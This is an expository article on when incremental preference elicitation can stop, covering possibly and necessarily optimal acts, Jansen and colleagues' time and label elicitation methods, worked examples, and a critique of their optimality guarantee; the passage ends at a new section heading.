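# When an optimal act can be identified before preferences are fully elicited: stopping rules for incremental preference elicitation

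## What has to be known before an act can be called optimal?

Preference elicitation means asking a decision maker questions to learn what they want. Analysts use it to help people choose medical treatments, and software uses it to recommend holidays or houses to rent. Incremental elicitation asks the questions one at a time, and each question together with its answer is an elicitation step. Recording a person's preferences in full can take thousands of steps, but the decision at hand may depend on only a handful of them. An incremental procedure can therefore test after each step whether some available option is already certain to be best. This condition is the stopping rule, and the questioning ends when it holds.

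A stopping test needs a definition of "best" that still applies when some preferences are unknown. Decision theory has a standard definition for when everything is known, and the definition for partial knowledge builds on it.

### A stroll and three umbrellas' worth of choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the standard model with a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a stroll. The states of the world are the things the walker cannot control, here rain or no rain. The consequences are what the walker may end up with. An act is an available option that yields one consequence in each state. The table below takes two acts from the encyclopedia and adds a third, carrying a leaky umbrella.

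| Act | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | very comfortable stroll | miserable wet stroll |
| Sound umbrella | comfortable stroll | comfortable stroll |
| Leaky umbrella | comfortable stroll | miserable wet stroll |

A utility function assigns each consequence a number, with higher numbers for better consequences. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its consequences in each state, weighted by the probabilities of the states. The orthodox theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility. Let the miserable stroll have utility 0, the very comfortable one 1, and the merely comfortable one v, which lies in between. If the probability of rain is p, then going without an umbrella has expected utility 1 − p, taking the sound umbrella has v, and taking the leaky one has (1 − p)v. With p = 0.5 and v = 0.8, these are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, so the walker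 should take the sound umbrella.

Fixing the two ends at 0 and 1 is harmless because stretching or shifting the whole scale never changes which act comes first. Changing v, however, can change which act comes first. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring such values with lotteries. The walker is offered a choice between a comfortable stroll for certain and a gamble between the very comfortable stroll and the miserable one. The odds are adjusted until the walker is indifferent, and v is then the chance of getting the very comfortable stroll.

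Ranking the three strolls doesn't determine v. Both v = 0.2 and v = 0.8 fit the ranking, but at even odds of rain, only the lower value makes it optimal to go out without an umbrella. A ranking is called ordinal information, while information about the size of the gaps between outcomes is called cardinal. Choices under uncertainty generally require some cardinal information.

### Why preferences are known only in part

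Preferences are often only partly known because nobody has asked about the rest yet. Ha and Haddawy (1999), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, add that preferences change over time, so an analyst may want to record only those that stay stable.

Further questions may also reveal nothing, because the person may be unable to compare the options. The textbook assumption of completeness requires that a person can compare any two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this always holds, using the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. An earlier version of its *Decision Theory* entry gives a more personal example, the choice between a career as a dancer and one as a doctor in remote regions. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically,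 because the person will end up choosing something. But most philosophers take preferences to be judgements, and a person can fail to have a judgement. Most decision theorists then require only that the person could fill the gaps in their preferences without contradiction.

Further questions can fill a gap in the elicited preferences if it exists only because those questions haven't been asked, but not if the person's own preferences are incomplete.

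In both cases the analyst is left with a set of compatible utility functions, which are those that agree with every answer so far. For a walker who has only ranked the strolls, every v strictly between 0 and 1 gives a compatible function. *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II* (2013) points out that functions that agree with the same partial ranking can be "strategically different", meaning that they order the available options differently.

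### Preference systems and credal sets

Jansen, Blocher and colleagues (2021), in *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences*, work with a structure that holds ordinal and cardinal preferences side by side and allows gaps in both. A preference system consists of a set of consequences and two relations:

- R1 ranks consequences. The pair (a, b) belongs to R1 if a is at least as desirable as b.
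- R2 ranks exchanges. The pair ((a, b), (c, d)) belongs to R2 if giving up b for a is at least as desirable as giving up d for c. Only pairs that already stand in R1 can enter R2.

Suppose the walker says that moving from a miserable stroll to a comfortable one is a bigger gain than moving from a comfortable stroll to a very comfortable one. That statement goes into R2.

A preference system is consistent if at least one utility function u, with values between 0 and 1, satisfies u(a) ≥ u(b) whenever (a, b) is in R1 and u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) whenever ((a, b), (c, d)) is in R2. In both cases, equality must hold exactly when the person is indifferent. Someone who strictly prefers a to b, b to c and c to a has an inconsistent system, because u(a) would have to be greater than itself. The walker's system is consistent. The new statement translates into v − 0 > 1 − v, or v > 0.5.

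With three strictly ranked consequences, the ranking already determines every comparison of exchanges except this one. The walker's preference system is therefore complete, but v can still lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1, so even a fully elicited preference system does not always determine a unique utility function.

During questioning, the analyst knows only part of the decision maker's true preference system. One preference system is a sub-system of another if its two relations are contained in the other's, and the answers collected so far should form a sub-system of the true one. *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty* (2022) uses a slightly wider definition that also lets a sub-system cover fewer consequences.

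Knowledge of the probabilities can be just as incomplete. A credal set is the set of probability distributions over the states that the decision maker regards as possible. For example, a forecast that puts the chance of rain between 50 and 70 per cent defines a credal set containing every distribution in that range. The set contains a single distribution when the probabilities are known exactly, and all distributions when nothing is known about them. Jansen and colleagues take the credal set as given, so their elicitation questions concern only preferences.

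### Possibly optimal and necessarily optimal

A choice function picks, from any set of acts, the subset it counts as optimal. With one utility function and one probability distribution, the obvious rule is to pick the acts with the highest expected utility. With many utility functions and many probability distributions, "optimal" can mean two different things.

An act is possibly optimal if it has the highest expected utility, perhaps tied with others, under at least one combination of a compatible utility function and a distribution in the credal set. It is necessarily optimal if this holds under every such combination. *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (2024) gives the same definitions for preference models in general. Each model that fits the answers has a set of best options. The possibly optimal options are the union of these sets,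 and the necessarily optimal options are their intersection. Possible optimality has a long history in work on uncertain preferences, and Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) relate it to the older criterion of E-admissibility in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*.

For the walker, the two notions come apart as follows.

| Information | Possibly optimal | Necessarily optimal |
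|---|---|---|
| Ranking only, 50% chance of rain | no umbrella, sound umbrella | none |
| Ranking and exchange, 50% chance of rain | sound umbrella | sound umbrella |
| Ranking and exchange, 50–70% chance of rain | sound umbrella | sound umbrella |
| Ranking and exchange, 30% chance of rain | no umbrella, sound umbrella | none |

The leaky umbrella is never optimal, because (1 − p)v is below v whenever there is some chance of rain and a comfortable stroll is preferred to a miserable one. The ranking is therefore enough to rule it out. At even odds of rain, the single answer about exchanges then settles the choice, without anyone learning whether v is 0.6 or 0.9. The same answer is enough when the forecast is vague, as long as the chance of rain is at least 50 per cent.

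In the last row, where the chance of rain is 30 per cent, the sound umbrella is best only if v is at least 0.7, and the walker has no more comparisons of exchanges to offer. To find out whether it is, the analyst would have to ask whether the walker prefers a comfortable stroll for certain to a 70 per cent chance of a very comfortable one and a 30 per cent chance of a soaking, which is the original decision.

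With finitely many acts and at least one compatible utility function, some act is always possibly optimal, but there may be no necessarily optimal act. A procedure that stops anyway needs another standard, such as minimax regret, which limits how much the choice could lose. If only one act is possibly optimal, it is also necessarily optimal, and Escamocher and colleagues would recommend it without further questions. A necessarily optimal act may not be the only possibly optimal one, because acts can tie. Suppose the walker owns only the two umbrellas and cannot rule out that the chance of rain is zero. The sound umbrella is necessarily optimal, but the leaky one is still possibly optimal because it does equally well if there is no chance of rain.

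Jansen and colleagues study two choice functions. One selects exactly the necessarily optimal acts. The other, interval dominance, is harder to satisfy. It selects an act only if the lowest expected utility the act could have is at least as high as the highest that any rival could have, even if the two figures come from different utility functions. In the umbrella example, with even odds of rain and only the ranking known, the sound umbrella's expected utility ranges from 0 to 1 and the leaky one's from 0 to 0.5. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance does not select the sound umbrella, although it has a higher expected utility than the leaky one under every compatible utility function.

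### The cost of asking everything

An analyst could avoid these complications by eliciting the whole preference system first. Jansen and colleagues count the questions this would take. Ranking n consequences for R1 involves n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten consequences require up to 45 questions. R2 requires many more, because each of the n² ordered pairs of consequences is compared with every other. That takes up to n²(n² − 1)/2 questions, which is 4,950 for ten consequences and 79,800 for twenty.

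These are upper bounds, and the ones for R2 are loose because they include exchanges of a consequence for itself or for a worse one. A decision maker who has strictly ranked ten consequences has 45 improvements left to compare with one another, which makes 990 questions. Some of the answers follow from others, but 990 questions is still far more than most people would answer to choose a holiday.

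Elicitation remains difficult when consequences are described by their attributes, such as price and travel time. In multi-attribute utility theory, the analyst first assesses a sub-utility function for each attribute and then finds the scaling coefficients that combine them. If the sub-utilities simply add up, each attribute needs one coefficient. Ha and Haddawy make the weaker assumption that preferences between gambles on any one attribute do not depend on the levels of the others. The utility function then needs a coefficient for every non-empty combination of attributes, which means 2ᵏ − 1 coefficients for k attributes, or 7 for three attributes and 255 for eight. Their impression is that analysts usually avoid this work by assuming a simpler formula, even when the evidence is against it. The resulting model is complete, but the preferences it represents differ somewhat from the decision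 maker's.

### Learning preferences or making one decision

Full elicitation makes sense if the aim is to know the preferences, for instance because the same preference model will serve many later decisions. Someone who faces a single decision needs much less. Escamocher and colleagues state the aim in that case as finding the person's most preferred alternative without ever knowing their true preferences.

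Their example is a choice between three houses to rent. Each has a score for rent, closeness to the city centre and bedrooms, with higher scores better. House A has (12.7, 5, 3), house B has (13, 3, 2) and house C has (10.5, 3, 2). The renter's utility is a weighted average of the scores, with true weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, which makes house A the best choice. House A scores higher than house C on every criterion, so C can be ruled out before the first question. House B scores 0.3 higher than A on rent, but 2 lower on closeness and 1 lower on bedrooms. House A is therefore best for any weights that put less than about 0.77 on rent. Once an answer establishes that the weight on rent is below this threshold, questioning can stop, even if the exact weights are still unknown.

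Ha and Haddawy (1997), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, observed that probabilities are fairly stable across problems, whereas utilities reflect the current objectives, so an analyst has to elicit them afresh each time. They proposed a "lazy" approach that alternates between discarding options that are provably worse and asking for one more trade-off. For example, a person planning a winter holiday might say they want warmth, good diving, a short journey and a low price. Those wishes eliminate many packages before anyone asks how much travel time good diving is worth.

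Ha and Haddawy tried the method on the treatment of deep venous thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein, with 1,022 candidate plans. The attributes were death, pulmonary embolism, bleeding and cost. Knowing only which direction was better on each attribute and how utility varied along it, the system cut the list to 91. The trade-off between bleeding and embolism reduced it to 25, and a trade-off with death reduced it to 4. Ha and Haddawy present this as narrowing the list without any question about cost. According to a footnote, however, the answers given by then happened to fix all the coefficients, so the full utility function was available after all, which weakens the example. Their stopping rule was also informal, since the process ended when the user found the remaining list acceptable, whether or not any plan on it was necessarily optimal.

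The 1997 paper also warns about what can be concluded from partial knowledge. A plan that does better on every attribute separately is better overall if utilities add, but it may not be if they multiply. Suppose two attributes are worthless without each other, so that utility is their product. One plan has equal chances of delivering all of the first attribute and none of the second, or the reverse. It averages 1/2 on each attribute, but its expected utility is zero. A rival plan averages only 5/12 on each, but half the time it delivers a third of both. Its expected utility is 1/18, so an analyst who rejected it for its lower averages would be rejecting the better plan.

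By 1999 Ha and Haddawy could drop the additive assumption, because they let the decision maker compare whole outcomes. Each comparison becomes a linear inequality on the unknown coefficients, and standard optimisation methods then identify which options can still be best. One broad preference can settle a comparison even when the coefficients are unknown. Suppose there are three yes-or-no attributes, each better present than absent, and a person prefers having the first without the second to having the second without the first, all else being equal. An outcome with the first and third attributes must then be better than a gamble that gives the second and third with probability 0.5, the first alone with probability 0.3 and the second alone with probability 0.2, because it is better than every prize in the gamble whatever the seven coefficients are.

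Jansen and colleagues cite the 1999 paper for a similar argument and turn the principle into a requirement that an elicitation procedure use no more questions than the chosen decision rule needs.

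## How does a procedure that stops at the first optimal act work?

Ha and Haddawy's 1999 method drew conclusions from whatever preferences the user supplied. They left it to later work to build a system that prompts the user for comparisons. The procedure of Jansen and colleagues does this, and it stops as soon as the answers identify an optimal act.

The analyst starts with a list of the available acts, the consequence that each act yields in each state, and a credal set for the states. Only the preferences over the consequences are missing. The procedure is a loop with four steps:

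1. Show the decision maker two consequences and ask which is better.
2. Add the answer to the preference system elicited so far. The ranking goes into R1, and whatever the answer reveals about strength of preference goes into R2.
3. Evaluate the choice function on this preference system.
4. If the choice set is empty, go back to step 1 with another pair. If it contains an act, stop and recommend that act.

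The analyst can run the test after every answer or only after every few. Jansen and colleagues prove that an act found this way is also optimal under the decision maker's full preferences if the answers meet certain assumptions. The loop can run out of pairs without finding an act, as it would for the walker who faces a 30 per cent chance of rain and has no necessarily optimal act.

In terms of computational learning theory, the goal of elicitation is to find an "optimal example" rather than to reconstruct an unknown concept. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) traces this comparison to Blum and colleagues in 2004.

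### Choice functions that can return nothing

The loop works only with a choice function that can return an empty set. Jansen (2025), in *Contributions to the Decision Theoretic Foundations of Machine Learning and Robust Statistics*, distinguishes a strong reading of choice sets, on which the set contains the optimal acts, from a weak reading, on which it contains the acts that the available information gives no reason to reject. Before the first question there is usually no reason to reject any act, so on the weak reading the set would contain every act and the loop would stop at once. The stopping rule needs the strong reading, on which the set stays empty until the answers establish that some act is optimal.

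Both choice functions that Jansen and colleagues use are of this kind. The ideas behind them go back to *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018). Pointwise dominance selects the necessarily optimal acts. Interval dominance selects an act if its lowest expected utility, over all compatible utility functions and distributions, is at least as high as the highest expected utility of every other act.

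Comparing figures from different utility functions makes sense only if the functions share a scale. Interval dominance therefore requires the analyst to know a worst consequence, which gets utility 0, and a best one, which gets utility 1, before the questioning begins. If the analyst doesn't know them, Jansen and colleagues suggest adding an artificial best and worst consequence to the list. Pointwise dominance doesn't require either consequence, because it compares the acts under one utility function at a time.

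Interval dominance also has a setting called the granularity, δ, which restricts the calculation to utility functions in which every strict preference corresponds to a utility difference of at least δ. If one exchange is strictly better than another, their utility gains must also differ by at least δ. The 2018 paper compares δ to the just noticeable difference in psychophysics, the smallest difference that a person can detect.

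With δ = 0, interval dominance never stops the questioning before pointwise dominance does. If the lowest expected utility for Y is at least as high as the highest for X, then Y does at least as well as X under every combination of utility function and distribution. The reverse doesn't hold, as we saw in the example of the two umbrellas.

### Time elicitation

Both choice functions can use information about strength of preference, which R2 represents. Asking about exchanges directly would take many hypothetical questions. Jansen and colleagues avoid these questions with two methods. In both, the decision maker only ranks consequences two at a time, and the analyst constructs R2 from other information recorded during the ranking.

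In time elicitation, the analyst records how long each ranking takes and treats a quicker answer as a sign of a stronger preference. Jansen had sketched the idea in a 2018 doctoral thesis, intending it for survey data that include response times. The paper gives the example of a jewellery trader, who can rank two very different gems at a glance but needs special tools to rank two that look alike. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence of the same pattern in food choices, but *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that in some difficult tasks errors are often faster than correct answers.

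Let t(a, b) be the time that the person takes to rank a above b. The analyst handles the possible answers as follows:

- If the person strictly prefers a to b, the pair (a, b) goes into R1 and the analyst records t(a, b).
- If the person is indifferent, both (a, b) and (b, a) go into R1. Both get the same fixed time, which is longer than any time recorded for a strict preference.
- If the person cannot compare a and b, nothing goes into R1. The pair gets a time of zero, which keeps it out of every comparison of strength.

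The analyst then adds ((a, b), (c, d)) to R2 whenever both pairs are in R1 and 0 < t(a, b) ≤ t(c, d). If ranking a above b took no longer than ranking c above d, the analyst treats exchanging b for a as at least as desirable as exchanging d for c.

This is legitimate only if times and preferences really do correspond. Assumption 1 states the correspondence for all pairs (a, b) and (c, d) in the person's true ranking:

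- t(c, d) > t(a, b) > 0 exactly when exchanging b for a is strictly more desirable than exchanging d for c.
- t(a, b) = t(c, d) > 0 exactly when the two exchanges are equally desirable.
- A pair takes the fixed maximum time exactly when the person is indifferent between its members.

Under Assumption 1, the answers collected at any point form a sub-system of the true preference system. Asking about every pair recovers the whole system, including R2, without any questions about exchanges.

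The assumption is hard to satisfy even for someone who generally decides faster when the choice is easier. It requires two preferences of equal strength to take exactly the same time, but times measured in milliseconds will hardly ever be equal. The method also cannot record that a person is unable to compare two exchanges, since any two recorded times can be put in order.

### Answers to questions nobody asked

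A faster version of time elicitation also uses transitivity. If the person prefers a to b and b to c, and has transitive preferences, the analyst can add the preference for a over c without asking. The pair then has no recorded time, so Jansen and colleagues calculate one. Their Assumption 2 is that, for strict preferences,

1/t(a, b) + 1/t(b, c) = 1/t(a, c).

Suppose the person ranks a above b in 0.3 seconds and b above c in 0.6 seconds. Solving for the missing time gives

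t(a, c) = t(a, b) × t(b, c) / (t(a, b) + t(b, c)) = 0.18/0.9 = 0.2 seconds.

The calculated time is shorter than both recorded times. This fits the idea behind the method, because a must be further above c than above b.

The formula treats 1/t as the size of a utility difference, and utility differences add up along a chain. In the example, 1/0.3 is twice 1/0.6, so the gap between a and b is twice the gap between b and c. If a has utility 1 and c has utility 0, then b must have utility 1/3. The procedure does not draw this conclusion because R2 contains only the order of the times, which implies only that b's utility is below 1/2.

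Under Assumption 3, if the person is indifferent between b and c, ranking a third consequence above b must take the same time as ranking it above c, and ranking b above a third consequence must take the same time as ranking c above it. After each answer, the analyst can use these rules to add every implied ranking and its time, then choose the next question from the remaining pairs. Eight consequences in a strict order form 28 pairs, but seven questions would be enough if they happened to cover the neighbouring pairs.

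The basic method needs only Assumption 1. Jansen and colleagues regard Assumptions 2 and 3 as rather strong because these treat times as measurements on a cardinal scale. To guard against errors from Assumption 2, they propose that once the procedure has found an optimal act, the analyst checks the constraints on which the result depends with the decision maker. If the decision maker does not support one of them, the questioning continues. With this check, the additive rule helps to find the act quickly, but the final decision does not depend on it.

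### Label elicitation

For people who reject Assumption 1, Jansen and colleagues offer label elicitation. The decision maker again ranks pairs of consequences, but also labels the strength of each preference from 1 to r, with higher labels for stronger preferences. The label 0 means indifference, "unknown" means a strict preference whose strength the person cannot state, and "none" means that the first consequence is not at least as desirable as the second.

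Let ℓ(a, b) be the label of the pair (a, b). The analyst puts the pair in R1 unless its label is "none". The analyst puts ((a, b), (c, d)) in R2 if ℓ(a, b) and ℓ(c, d) are numbers and ℓ(a, b) is higher, or if both are 0.

Assumption 4 is that the labels report the ranking correctly:

- ℓ(a, b) = 0 exactly when the person is indifferent between a and b.
- ℓ(a, b) is "unknown" or a number from 1 to r, and ℓ(b, a) is "none", exactly when the person strictly prefers a to b.
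- ℓ(a, b) and ℓ(b, a) are both "none" exactly when the person cannot compare a and b.

Assumption 5 is that the labels never contradict the true strengths. For all pairs in the person's true ranking:

- If ℓ(a, b) > ℓ(c, d), then exchanging b for a is strictly more desirable than exchanging d for c.
- If ℓ(a, b) = ℓ(c, d) = 0, then the two exchanges are equally desirable.
- The person cannot compare the two exchanges exactly when at least one of the pairs has the label "unknown".

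Assumptions 4 and 5 together guarantee that the elicited preferences form a sub-system of the true ones. They require less precision from the decision maker than Assumption 1, under which two equal times count as proof of equal strength. Two preferences with the label 2 may differ in strength, so the analyst concludes nothing from the shared label.

The treatment of incomparable exchanges is cruder. If a person cannot compare two exchanges, one of them must be labelled "unknown", and it then counts as incomparable with every other exchange. A person who could compare it with a third exchange has no way to report this.

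Labels also make transitivity less useful, because they cannot be added. If the person prefers a to b and b to c, both with label 1, then the preference for a over c could have any label from 1 to r. If any preference in a chain has the top label r, the implied preference must also have label r. Otherwise the analyst has to ask for the label or enter it as "unknown", which is safe but loses information.

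Recovering the full preference system also requires Assumption 6, that the person gives the same numbered label to two preferences of different strength only if they use every label from 1 to r. With n² + 1 labels for n consequences, there are more labels than ordered pairs, so at least one label goes unused and equal labels must mean equal strength. Eight consequences would require 65 labels, and few people could distinguish 65 strengths of preference.

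The hierarchical version can work with as few as two labels because it repeats the labelling. After the first round, the analyst collects the pairs that share a numbered label and asks the person to label them again relative to one another. If two pairs both get label 2 in the first round and then labels 3 and 1 in the second, the pair with the history (2, 3) ranks above the pair with the history (2, 1). A group needs no further rounds once it contains at most r pairs or leaves one of the labels unused. This version requires Assumption 7, that the person can adapt the labels to each smaller group.

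This version can require more answers than a single round would, but each answer is easier to give. With n consequences and r labels, the number of rounds is at most (n² − r)/(r − 1), rounded up, plus one. If r is greater than n², the limit is one round. For eight consequences and three labels, the limit is 32 rounds, the worst case, in which nearly all the pairs land in the same group every time.

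Jansen expects many users to find it easier to place a preference on one of, say, four levels than to give it a precise number. Jansen's intended applications include online surveys, where recording times is technically easy, and recommender systems. In 2025 Jansen still listed real-world applications as future research.

### Eight consequences, four answers

Jansen and colleagues demonstrate the loop on a decision between two acts, X1 and X2, with eight consequences, a1 to a8. The four states, s1 to s4, each have probability 1/4.

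| Act | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | a8 | a5 | a2 | a3 |
| X2 | a7 | a6 | a4 | a1 |

The decision maker regards a8 as the best consequence and a1 as the worst. In between, a6 and a7 are both better than a4 and a5, which are both better than a2 and a3. The decision maker cannot compare a6 with a7, a4 with a5, or a2 with a3. The analyst knows none of this at the start.

Even the complete ranking would not settle the decision, because X1 has the better consequence in states s1 and s4 and X2 has the better one in s2 and s3. The choice depends on how large the differences are, so the analyst asks about the acts' two consequences in one state at a time. The decision maker can use labels from 1 to 5.

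| Step | Question | Answer | Label | Choice set under pointwise dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a8 or a7? | a8 | 2 | empty |
| 2 | a6 or a5? | a6 | 1 | empty |
| 3 | a3 or a1? | a3 | 3 | empty |
| 4 | a4 or a2? | a4 | 2 | X1 |

To see why the loop stops at step 4, write u1 for the utility of a1, u2 for the utility of a2, and so on. Because each state has probability 1/4, four times the difference between the expected utilities of X1 and X2 is

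(u8 + u5 + u2 + u3) − (u7 + u6 + u4 + u1)

= [(u8 − u7) − (u6 − u5)] + [(u3 − u1) − (u4 − u2)].

The first square bracket compares the preference for a8 over a7 (label 2) with the preference for a6 over a5 (label 1), so it is positive under every compatible utility function. The second compares the preference for a3 over a1 (label 3) with the preference for a4 over a2 (label 2), so it is positive too. X1 therefore has the higher expected utility whatever the exact numbers are.

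After step 3, either X1 or X2 could still be better. Suppose that u8 − u7 is 0.2, u6 − u5 is 0.1 and u3 − u1 is 0.3, which fits the first three labels. The sum is then 0.4 − (u4 − u2), and nobody has yet asked about a4 and a2. X1 is better if u4 − u2 is below 0.4, and X2 if it is above.

The four labels imply five comparisons between exchanges, and the argument uses two of them. The analyst stops without knowing whether the preference for a8 over a7 is stronger than the preference for a4 over a2, since both have label 2. Most of the ranking is also unknown. For instance, the analyst has not asked whether a7 is better than a3.

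Asking for every preference directly would take 28 questions about pairs and up to 2,016 comparisons of exchanges. Most of the saving comes from the labels, because labelling all 28 pairs would already replace the questions about exchanges. Early stopping then reduces the number of labelled answers from 28 to 4. The choice of questions also helped, since Jansen and colleagues did not draw the four pairs at random. They point out that there is no obvious way to extend the state-by-state comparison to more than two acts.

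Response times could replace the labels. In the paper's version, the decision maker takes 0.2 seconds to rank a3 above a1, 0.3 seconds for a8 above a7, 0.35 seconds for a4 above a2 and 0.5 seconds for a6 above a5. Both square brackets are again positive, because 0.3 is less than 0.5 and 0.2 is less than 0.35. Two of the times are inconsistent with the decision maker's true preferences as given in the paper. The preference for a4 over a2 is stronger than the preference for a8 over a7, so under Assumption 1 it should have taken less time. Swapping the two times fixes this and leaves the result unchanged.

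### The same answers with vague probabilities

The four answers can also be enough when the probabilities are uncertain. Jansen and colleagues replace the equal probabilities with a credal set that contains every distribution in which s1 is at least as likely as s2, s2 at least as likely as s4, and s4 at least as likely as s3. With π1 to π4 for the probabilities of the states, the difference in expected utility between X1 and X2 is

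[π1(u8 − u7) − π2(u6 − u5)] + [π4(u3 − u1) − π3(u4 − u2)].

In the first bracket, the larger utility difference has the larger probability. State s1 is the most likely of the four, so π1 is at least 1/4 and the bracket is positive. The second bracket is also positive, or zero if s3 and s4 both have probability zero. X1 is therefore better under every distribution in the credal set, and the loop again stops after four answers.

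The argument requires only that s1 is at least as likely as s2 and that s4 is at least as likely as s3, so it doesn't use the comparison between s2 and s4. With no information about the probabilities, no number of answers would make either act necessarily optimal, because X1 would be better if s1 were certain and X2 would be better if s2 were certain.

### Interval dominance on the same example

Interval dominance would not yet stop after the four answers. Suppose the analyst knows from the start that a8 is the best consequence and a1 the worst, so that u8 = 1 and u1 = 0, and sets δ to 0. With equal probabilities again, the expected utility of X1 can be as low as 0.25, a limit approached when the utility of a7 is close to 1 and those of a2, a3 and a5 are close to 0. The expected utility of X2 can approach 0.75, when the utilities of a4, a6 and a7 are close to 1. Since 0.25 is less than 0.75,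 the choice set is empty.

These two extremes cannot occur together. When X1 is close to 0.25, the four answers imply that X2 is lower still, and when X2 is close to 0.75, they imply that X1 is higher. Pointwise dominance accounts for this, but interval dominance uses each act's range separately.

Further questions narrow the ranges, but when δ = 0 the ranges never separate. The table gives the limits of the expected utilities after four answers and after full elicitation.

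| Preferences elicited | Granularity δ | Range for X1 | Range for X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four answers | 0 | 0.250 to 1.000 | 0.000 to 0.750 |
| All preferences | 0 | 0.500 to 0.625 | 0.500 to 0.521 |
| All preferences | 0.01 | 0.525 to 0.615 | 0.503 to 0.518 |

In the second row, X2 can still reach 0.521 while X1 can fall to 0.500, so the procedure would ask every question and end without a recommendation. With a small granularity of δ = 0.01, however, the lowest value for X1 is above the highest for X2, so interval dominance selects X1.

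The 2018 paper by Jansen and colleagues suggests a way to choose δ for related criteria based on the same intervals. The analyst raises δ until the criterion separates the acts, then asks whether the decision maker is willing to disregard utility differences smaller than this δ. Here the ranges separate once δ reaches about 0.0074, on a scale where the worst consequence has utility 0 and the best has utility 1.

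## When does an act chosen on partial preferences remain optimal under the full ones?

In the example with eight consequences, stopping after four of a possible 28 answers is safe only if no further true answer could remove X1 from the choice set. Jansen and colleagues prove that none could, for both pointwise and interval dominance (Proposition 6).

### The guarantee and its proof

Let T be the decision maker's true preference system and S the system that the analyst has elicited after some number of steps. Let C(S) and C(T) be the choice sets that a choice function gives for the two systems, with the same acts and the same credal set. Proposition 6 states that if an act is in C(S), then it is also in C(T). It has three conditions:

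- The choice function is pointwise dominance, or interval dominance with a granularity δ of at least 0 and less than 1.
- T is consistent. For interval dominance it must also be δ-consistent, which means that some compatible utility function respects all the minimum differences that δ imposes.
- The answers satisfy Assumption 1 if the analyst uses time elicitation, or Assumptions 4 and 5 if the analyst uses label elicitation.

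In the proof, S is a sub-system of T because the answers are true. Let U(S) and U(T) be the sets of utility functions compatible with each system. Every comparison in S is also in T, so any function that satisfies the constraints of T also satisfies those of S, and U(T) is a subset of U(S). This nesting holds when each answer can only shrink the set of compatible functions and never removes the true function.

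Under pointwise dominance, an act X in C(S) has at least as high an expected utility as every rival under every function in U(S) and every distribution in the credal set. Since U(T) is a subset of U(S), the same holds for every function in U(T), so X is in C(T).

For interval dominance, the proof compares the limits of each act's range. Fewer functions can only raise the lowest expected utility of an act and lower the highest. For any rival Y, this gives a chain of inequalities:

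lowest for X under T ≥ lowest for X under S ≥ highest for Y under S ≥ highest for Y under T.

The middle inequality is the reason that the analyst stopped, and the two outer ones follow from nesting.

The umbrella example illustrates the chain with numbers. Suppose the chance of rain is 70 per cent and the walker has given the answer about exchanges, so that v, the utility of a comfortable stroll, lies between 0.5 and 1. The sound umbrella is worth at least 0.5, going without is worth 0.3, and the leaky umbrella is worth at most 0.3, so interval dominance selects the sound umbrella. If the analyst later learned that v is 0.8, the lowest value for the sound umbrella would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and the highest value for the leaky one would fall from 0.3 to 0.24.

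### Why a bare sub-system is not enough

Jansen and colleagues write that the nesting used in this proof is easy to verify from their definition of a sub-system, but the definition is not enough, because inclusion of the two relations alone does not imply the nesting.

The sets of compatible functions for a preference system and its sub-system may not be nested, because a preference system represents strict preference by the absence of a pair. If R1 contains (a, b) but not (b, a), then a is strictly better than b, and every compatible function must have u(a) > u(b). Suppose the person is indifferent between a and b, so the true R1 contains both pairs. A system that contains only (a, b) is a sub-system by the definition, but its compatible functions all have u(a) > u(b), while those of the true system have u(a) = u(b). The two sets therefore have no function in common.

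Despite this mistake, a pointwise dominant act is still optimal under the true function as long as the elicited system is consistent. If the true function is mixed with any function compatible with the elicited system, the mixture satisfies all the elicited constraints, including the strict ones, however small the compatible function's positive weight ε is. An act that is optimal under every such mixture is also optimal under the true function, which is the limit of the mixtures as ε goes to zero.

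Interval dominance with a positive δ can select an act that is not in the choice set under the true preferences. Suppose there are four consequences, a best one, a worst one, and a and b in between. The person is indifferent between a and b and cannot compare one exchange with another. The analyst sets δ = 0.1 and enters (a, b) without (b, a). Act X yields the best consequence with probability 0.85 and the worst otherwise, so it is worth 0.85. Act Y yields b for certain. The elicited system requires a to be at least 0.1 above b and the best consequence to be at least 0.1 above a. This limits b to 0.8, so interval dominance selects X. Under the true preferences, a and b have the same utility, so only the gap below the best consequence remains. Then b can be worth 0.9, and X is no longer in the choice set.

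Pointwise dominance also fails if the elicited system is inconsistent. Suppose the person is indifferent between a, b and c, and the analyst enters (a, b), (b, c) and (c, a) but not the reverse pairs. All three pairs belong to the true R1, so they form a sub-system, but together they require u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a), which no function satisfies. Since there are no compatible functions, every act is trivially optimal under all of them, and the choice set contains even the worst act. Ha and Haddawy point out that contradictory comparisons can leave no admissible utility function in their model either. The analyst therefore has to check that a compatible function exists before trusting a non-empty choice set.

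The nesting is restored if every strict preference in the elicited system, whether between consequences or between exchanges, is also strict in the true system. Any function that represents the true system then satisfies every elicited constraint, with equality where the elicited system has indifference and strict inequality where it has strict preference. The nesting then holds with or without a positive δ.

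Both elicitation procedures meet this requirement if the answers satisfy their assumptions. When the person reports indifference between a and b, the analyst enters (a, b) and (b, a) at once. Two equal times in time elicitation, or two labels of 0 in label elicitation, likewise put the comparison of exchanges into R2 in both directions. Proposition 6 therefore holds for the procedures it covers if the analyst enters both directions of an indifference before running the stopping test.

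If the only question is "Is a at least as good as b?", a "yes" doesn't show whether the preference is strict, so the analyst should translate it into u(a) ≥ u(b) rather than a strict inequality. The sets are then nested as well.

### An act has to beat only its rivals

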